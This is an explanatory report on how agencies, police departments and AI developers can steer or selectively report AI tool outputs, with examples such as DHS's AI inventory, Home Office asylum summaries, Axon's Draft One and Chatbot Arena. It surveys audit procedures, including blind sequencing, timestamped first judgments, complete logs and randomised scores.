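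### Human review at Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and the border agency CBP, has used human review to keep some AI tools out of the high-impact class. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), in January 2026 the department's public AI inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not, and another 46 as presumed high-impact "but determined not". For most of those 46, the department reasoned that the tool only supported a decision.

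ELITE, the ICE software that maps possible deportation targets, is one of the 46. DHS says in its inventory entry for *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* that the AI only extracts addresses from records such as rap sheets and warrants. It says officers "review and validate" the results before deciding what to do, and base enforcement on a full investigation.

This position has some merit, since copying an address out of a warrant is clerical work and M-25-21 accepts that AI can contribute to a decision without being a principal basis for it. But Vought also states that a tool can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so human review cannot determine whether it is. Just Security, discussing the same phrase in Biden administration rules, points out that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor. By its account, DHS seems to have relied on human review under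 those rules too.

An address can be an important factor in choosing which door to knock on. The ICE officer who testified in Oregon about a raid based on an ELITE lead did not know what data the lead came from, so it is doubtful that anyone had validated it properly. But one officer's testimony does not show how others work. The inventory entry also describes only the part of ELITE that reads addresses, and the confidence scores may come from another part of the software.

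In a discussion of automation bias, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that people cannot review an output without being influenced by it. One of Froude's examples, CBP's surveillance towers, also shows a different problem. The towers alert agents when they detect a person, vehicle or animal near the border. DHS says the AI "merely alerts", which leaves the decision to the agents. Agents can check an alert by looking at the picture, but they can't check all the places where the tower raised no alert. In this respect, they are like an official who sees only the outputs someone else chose to pass on.

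DHS's inventory lists Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that ICE and CBP agents have used since May 2025, as high-impact, so Froude goes too far in writing that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools that way. But some of the safeguards that go with the label were not yet in place in January, when ICE was still working on the app's impact assessment and had no appeal process for people the app misidentified.

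The department filled in most of the missing information in July, about three months after the deadline. It also stopped classifying a CBP identity app for travelers as high-impact, without giving a reason, and deleted what it had published about managing the app's risks, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). DHS did not respond to FedScoop's requests for comment on either version of the inventory.

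Under the argument from human review, the more convincingly an agency shows that its officers make up their own minds, the fewer safeguards it has to provide. Oddly, a tool that officers used only to justify decisions they had already made would not be the basis for any of them, and so might need no safeguards at all. Human review is also weak evidence that a decision is good. ICE supervisors always had the final say over the detention tool's recommendations, including after it stopped recommending release.

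### AI summaries in asylum cases

British asylum caseworkers decide each claim themselves, with help from two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One summarizes the claimant's interview, and the other answers questions about conditions in the claimant's home country. The Home Office, the department responsible for immigration, defends the tools as more efficient.

The results of the department's own pilot, published in April 2025, showed that 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate or left something out. The department removed those summaries from the trial, and a year later it gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests, reports that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. It adds that spot checks found a higher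 error rate than the pilot had. Open Rights Group campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions.

At that rate, experts would check 30 of every 10,000 summaries. If 9% were faulty, as in the pilot, the experts would find about three faulty summaries and leave nearly 900 for caseworkers to catch. Thirty checks are also too few to measure the error rate well. With 9% of summaries faulty, the experts would find no errors about 6% of the time. The department may have produced far more than 10,000 summaries, and a few hundred random checks would give a reasonable estimate of the error rate but still correct almost none of the errors.

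The low figure therefore matters most if caseworkers don't check the summaries themselves. They have a reason to check, since 23% of those in the pilot said they were not fully confident in the tool. Open Rights Group overstates its case when it claims that there is "no quality assurance" for the summaries, because there are spot checks, though limited ones.

More expert checks would find mistakes in the machine's summaries, but they would not show whether caseworkers use the summaries selectively. Suppose a claimant gives two dates for an arrest and later explains the discrepancy, but the summary leaves out the explanation. A caseworker who already doubts the claimant might accept that summary, yet reread the whole transcript whenever a summary makes a doubtful claimant look honest. An expert comparing summaries with transcripts would notice the missing explanation but would not see which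 summaries the caseworker chose to check. There is no evidence that caseworkers check summaries selectively in this way.

Claimants would struggle to find out, because the Home Office does not tell them that it used AI to summarize their interviews. It has also refused to release the prompts used to generate the summaries, or details of staff training and testing. A prompt to "list inconsistencies in the account" would produce a very different summary from one to "list evidence supporting the claim", and caseworkers who relayed either summary faithfully would pass on its slant. In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act will require authorities to tell people when a high-risk system helps decide their asylum claims.

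### Developers who test their own models

AI companies are also operators when they test their own models and report the results. They choose the tests, the model version and the settings, and they have an interest in good scores because they usually want to release the model.

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by asking visitors to vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. A statistical formula converts the votes into a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

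To test how much this could matter, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other developers between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance. A company that publishes only the higher score can get a better ranking by luck. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

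The advantage grows with the number of attempts. Judging by the margins of error, chance typically moves a score by about 11 points. If a company tested identical copies and published the best score, it would overstate the model's true score by about 6 points on average with two copies, 17 with ten, and 22 with 27.

Meta's versions presumably differed, so some of the difference between their scores would have been real. Trying several candidates and releasing the best is ordinary engineering, and Singh and colleagues accept that companies can have valid reasons to test in private. They could not see the private versions' scores, so their study shows only that Meta could have picked the best score. They recommend that the site publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

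Selective publication does not by itself show that a company had already decided to release a model. Meta may have used the votes to choose which version to release, or executives could have fixed the version and the date beforehand and used the tests only to find a flattering number. The leaderboard would look the same in both cases. Dated records of when the company chose the version, and of what it planned to do if the scores were poor, would help show which happened.

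Governments rely on developers' own tests for evidence of whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model (one of the most capable), they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.

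SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This is one of the few provisions that could apply to a developer who ran ten tests and published the only reassuring one. But the state would first have to learn about the other nine tests, probably from a whistleblower.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), in the trade publication The Paypers, reports that the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither New York nor California requires an outside audit, but developers in California must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments.

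Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar to the other two laws but also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors can see. If a developer gives them only the results it chose to publish, they could confirm that every number is correct without learning that the developer had run the same test 27 times.

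## Procedures that check the operator

To learn what a developer or official left out, an auditor needs records that the operator does not control. Ideally, the checks start before the operator knows which results will be welcome. Several procedures help, but each prevents only some kinds of steering, and ordinary office habits can undermine most of them.

### Hiding the wanted answer

Forensic examiners can rarely work completely blind, because their job is often to compare evidence with a suspect's sample. The cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and his colleagues therefore control the order in which examiners receive information. Under their method, *linear sequential unmasking*, a fingerprint examiner studies the mark from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains an expanded version, in which examiners start with the least biasing,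 most objective and most relevant information.

An examiner who has already seen a suspect's print may begin to find its features in a smudged mark. Examining the mark first keeps the examiner from working backward from the suspect to the evidence. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Government investigators found circular reasoning in the case, and Dror notes in *Biased and Biasing* that this was partly why the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in sequence. ShotSpotter's analysts could follow the same rule by counting the shots before reading what police had asked for. But the method does not control whether police request an analysis or whether they report the result.

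There is good evidence that examiners need this protection. A systematic review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, that showed confirmation bias. It is less certain that changing the order in which examiners see information helps. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged the manner of death, such as suicide or homicide, in cases with a single gunshot wound. Those who saw the autopsy findings first still changed their conclusions to fit the background information that came later. They may have been right to do so, because a single wound can look much the same in a suicide as in a homicide. If participants record a conclusion at each stage, a reader can at least see what changed their minds.

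The method can fail by accident in a busy laboratory. Someone has to hold back the suspect's sample and the police theory until the examiner is ready, and in a small office that person may be the examiner. A detective who phones to ask how the comparison is going may reveal which answer the police want. At the roadside, a dog handler knows his own suspicions, even if his certification test hid the location of the drugs from him.

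### The order of a computer's list

A fingerprint database can also suggest an answer to the examiner because, like face recognition software, it returns a ranked list of candidates with similarity scores. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether the ranking affects the examiner's judgment. They gave 23 qualified examiners 160 marks each as part of the examiners' normal work, without telling them about the experiment. Half of the marks came with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20, for 55,200 comparisons in total. About half of the lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

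The examiners made 49 false identifications, which clustered in the first two positions of the lists. In 37 of these, the examiner had marked more than one print on the same list as a match, probably by clicking the wrong button. The remaining 12 were still concentrated near the top. Some examiners picked a wrong print even though the true match was further down the list.

Position had less effect on missed matches. Examiners missed 27% of the true matches, and this share did not differ significantly by position. But when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss a match that was not at the top.

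The ranking may not have caused all of the false identifications. The software lists the most similar prints first, so the wrong candidates at the top were also the easiest to mistake for a match. In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled some of the lists, and the 31 false identifications still clustered near the top. This makes similarity a less likely explanation, although the analysis combined the shuffled lists with unshuffled ones.

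A laboratory could shuffle every list and hide the scores so that the ranking could not influence how examiners interpret the candidates. The examiners in the experiment had to compare every candidate, but some jurisdictions let examiners stop once they find a match. An examiner there could stop at a lookalike early in a shuffled list and never reach the right print. Shuffling also does not control who chooses to run the search or which mark they use.

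### Writing down a judgment first

Officials can also record a provisional decision before they see the output. If the system timestamps that decision, an auditor can tell whether the output changed it or only matched it. The official can then no longer present a matching output as the reason for the decision.

Judging a case before seeing a machine's output can protect people from the machine's mistakes. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. A supposed AI system also assessed each case, and in the last one its assessment contradicted the witnesses. People who saw the wrong assessment before judging were less accurate than those who judged first. Part of that difference follows from the design, since those who judged first had not yet seen the assessment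 and could not be misled by it.

However, people may cling to an opinion once they have recorded it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI tool. Some saw the tool's answers along with the X-ray, and others only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The tool was more accurate than the radiologists, so they were sometimes wrong to resist it. Diagnosing first did not take any longer, though.

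Other studies differ on how firmly people hold to a first opinion. *First Impressions* (2026) found that people who had already read customer reviews often kept their opinion unchanged after seeing an AI summary. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved puzzles and then saw an AI's answers. When the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to its answer by 42%, after allowing for whether either answer was correct. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were more flexible. On average they moved about halfway from their first estimate to the AI's, and they gave the AI more weight when short of time.

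Stubbornness is less of a problem for an audit than for a diagnosis. A radiologist who refuses to reconsider may miss a disease, but the record will correctly show that the tool did not affect the result.

The record fails if the operator has already seen the output. In a German breast screening program, the list of pending mammograms showed whether an AI had tagged each one as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists read the ones tagged normal in the AI-supported software, then switched to other software for the rest. One motive was that difficult scans were easier to discuss if all the radiologists had used the same software. But the difficult scans then went into the group read without AI, even though the radiologists knew that the AI had not tagged them normal, so the researchers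 had to change their analysis.

### Records of every query and draft

An official might ask a chatbot five times and file only one answer. A log of every input, setting, output and edit preserves evidence of the other four, provided operators cannot alter it. AI-written police reports show how much a log's usefulness as a check depends on what it includes.

Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, drafts police reports from the audio recorded by an officer's camera. EFF, a digital rights organization, reported in July 2025 that the software did not keep the draft. Once officers had edited the text, copied it into their department's records system and closed the window, no record showed which words were theirs and which were the software's. An Axon product manager had explained that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company did not want to create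 "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

Another Axon employee pointed out that nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type in a word processor. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, combines the work of two authors. A court may need to know whether a false statement in the report came from the officer or the software. Some departments could not find their AI-written reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said theirs were not searchable, while the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 by searching for a disclosure at the bottom of each report.

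California's governor signed SB 524 on October 10, 2025. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* describes it as the first state law to require police to disclose when they use AI to draft reports. According to the text on FindLaw, a report must name the AI program, and police must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. They must also record who used the AI and what footage it drew on. An earlier version of the bill would have required police to keep every draft.

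Axon has since added a way to keep drafts. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the feature is off until a department turns it on, and it saves only the original text, not each later edit. An auditor can still compare that text with the signed report to see what the officer changed overall.

A more serious gap is that SB 524 does not require anyone to keep the notes officers give the software before the first draft. Officers can type or dictate notes for the software to work into the report, and departments can let them generate a draft without any recording. Draft One does not store the notes, though its audit trail shows whether the officer added any. If an officer types that a driver seemed nervous, the note is legitimate, because officers are supposed to add what the camera did not hear. But the first draft will include it and match the final report, so a reader may think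 the software picked it up from the conversation.

The audit trail does record one way of changing the input. Departments can block Draft One for some incident types, such as felonies. If the software blocks a draft and the officer changes the incident type to get one, the trail shows both attempts.

Departments can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words in a draft before submitting it. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer in a hurry could reach the target without checking any facts. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people looking for problems in generative AI submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without edits. Some of those drafts may not have needed editing, but one participant admitted to spending little time thinking about them.

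Even a complete log of outputs cannot show whether the decision came first. If an analyst calculates a man's score at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the log will record that time, but the analyst may have already put him on a list on Monday. Some Los Angeles police areas listed people in this way before adding points. To detect this, the system must also time-stamp the decision and lock the entry. The AI Act's logging duties cover what the system does, not when an official decides. Even with a time stamp, an official can decide privately, wait for the score and then enter the decision. If an office enters a week's decisions on Friday afternoon, the time stamps won't show when each decision was made, even if no one is trying to hide anything.

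### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Many agencies require officials to write down a reason when they override an output. Auditors can then see the overrides and test the reasons. If a judge cites a weapon as the reason for rejecting a low score, an auditor can check how the judge treated other armed defendants.

If officials must give a reason only when they reject an output, accepting it becomes easier. Suppose accepting an output takes one minute and rejecting it takes ten. An official who doubts the output in 10 of the day's cases can save 90 minutes by accepting it in all of them. An official who had already made a decision that matches the output never has to explain that decision.

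The evidence on how much this matters is indirect. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues describe a screen with two buttons, one to confirm the tool's assessment and one to change it. Staff disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it rates high risk reoffend. Staff never record their own judgment first, so nobody can tell how much of this agreement is genuine rather than deference or convenience.

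*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's mistakes, even when this meant the extra work of getting a supervisor's approval.

An agency could remove the difference in effort by asking officials for a short reason in every case, before they see the output. Stock phrases would still be a problem, as they were in Kentucky, where judges only had to say "flight risk". An auditor could count how often each official repeats the same phrase and check whether it also fits cases the official decided the other way.

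### Sending the output to someone else

An operator cannot quietly leave out an unwelcome result if the system also sends it to the affected person, their lawyer or an auditor. The recipient can also see whether the operator edited it.

SB 524 makes police keep the first draft but does not require them to give it to the defendant. A defense lawyer can at least learn from the disclosure on the report that there is a draft to ask for. "Due process requires transparency," said Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association in a press release from the California State Senate. She argued that police accounts often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors.

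The evidence for sending outputs directly comes from individual cases rather than experiments. In Robert Williams's case, for example, a defense lawyer who received the full search results could have asked why the software had apparently missed Williams's current license photo.

Some outputs also should not be sent to everyone. A face search can return hundreds of photos, nearly all of people who had nothing to do with the crime. An independent auditor could hold the list without exposing those people to a stranger. Whoever receives an output also needs the input, because a chatbot's "yes" means little without the question. An official could still get around these checks by trying out questions on a personal phone and entering only the one that gave the wanted answer into the official system.

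### Changing the score to see what happens

Records can show when a decision came first, but an experiment is the best way to find out whether scores influence decisions. Researchers would randomly assign different scores to comparable cases and see whether the decisions differed. But deliberately lowering someone's score would be unfair.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes a way around this problem, which the researchers used in 2022 admissions at a selective US university. They trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications. Both models rated applicants from 1 to 10 and were about equally accurate at predicting admission, but they gave different ratings to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's rating to show the admissions officers, who did not know which model it came from. No applicant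 received a rating from a model that the researchers knew to be worse.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different ratings, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher rating and about 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference did not grow consistently when the two ratings were further apart.

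Yet admission rates rose steadily with the rating that officers saw. The experiment suggests that this happened because the models and the officers mostly favored the same applicants for the same reasons. Someone who looked only at the files might have concluded instead that the ratings strongly influenced the officers' decisions.

The experiment could not rule out an effect of up to about 1 percentage point, which would be a quarter of a 4% admission rate. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many applications. The results also don't show whether officers ignored the ratings or used them but discounted small differences. The university had presented the ratings as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, so any officers who gave the ratings little weight did nothing wrong.

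To find officials who use scores to justify decisions they have already made, researchers would also need to record when officials cite a score. If randomly changing the score affects how often an official mentions it but not what the official decides, the official is probably citing scores for support rather than using them to decide. Researchers would need to check each official separately, because an office where one person follows the scores and another defies them might show no overall effect. The test would also fail if managers allowed it only in routine cases, where no plausible score would change the decision.

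### An audit of 1,000 cases

An agency can combine several of these records in an ordinary audit. Suppose a tool rates people as high or low risk, and officials decide whether to detain them. Each official enters a first decision before seeing the rating, and the system timestamps and locks that decision. The log keeps every rating, whether or not the official mentions it. An auditor then checks which of 1,000 final case files mention the rating. All numbers in this example are invented.

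| Tool's rating | Official's first decision | Cases | Decisions changed after seeing the rating | Files that mention the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Detain | 240 | 0 | 216 |
| Low risk | Release | 340 | 0 | 306 |
| High risk | Release | 160 | 8 | 20 |
| Low risk | Detain | 260 | 13 | 20 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **21** | **562** |

Officials mentioned the rating in all 21 cases where it changed their decision. Of the 562 files that mention a rating, 543 (97%) therefore cite one that supports the final decision. A court that saw only the files would think the tool and the officials almost always agreed. In the log, the rating matched the official's first decision in only 580 of the 1,000 cases (58%). Chance alone would have produced a match about 50% of the time, because officials initially chose to detain half of these people.

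Officials mentioned the rating in 90% of cases where it matched their first decision and in about 10% of cases where it did not. In 522 files, officials cited the rating as support for a decision they had already entered.

This proves selective reporting but not a motive. If the agency's form asks only for "factors supporting the decision", officials may have filled it in as instructed. The auditor could look for a motive by counting repeat runs. Suppose officials ran the tool again in 81 of the 420 cases where it disagreed with them, but in only 9 of the 580 where it agreed. The form would not explain that difference, and officials who merely distrusted the data would have rerun the tool about as often when it agreed with them as when it disagreed.

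The audit also cannot show whether the tool or the official was right. Officials detained 240 people without mentioning their low ratings, and may have had information about some of them that was not in the tool's data. The auditor could give those ratings to the detainees' lawyers, who could then ask the officials what information they had.
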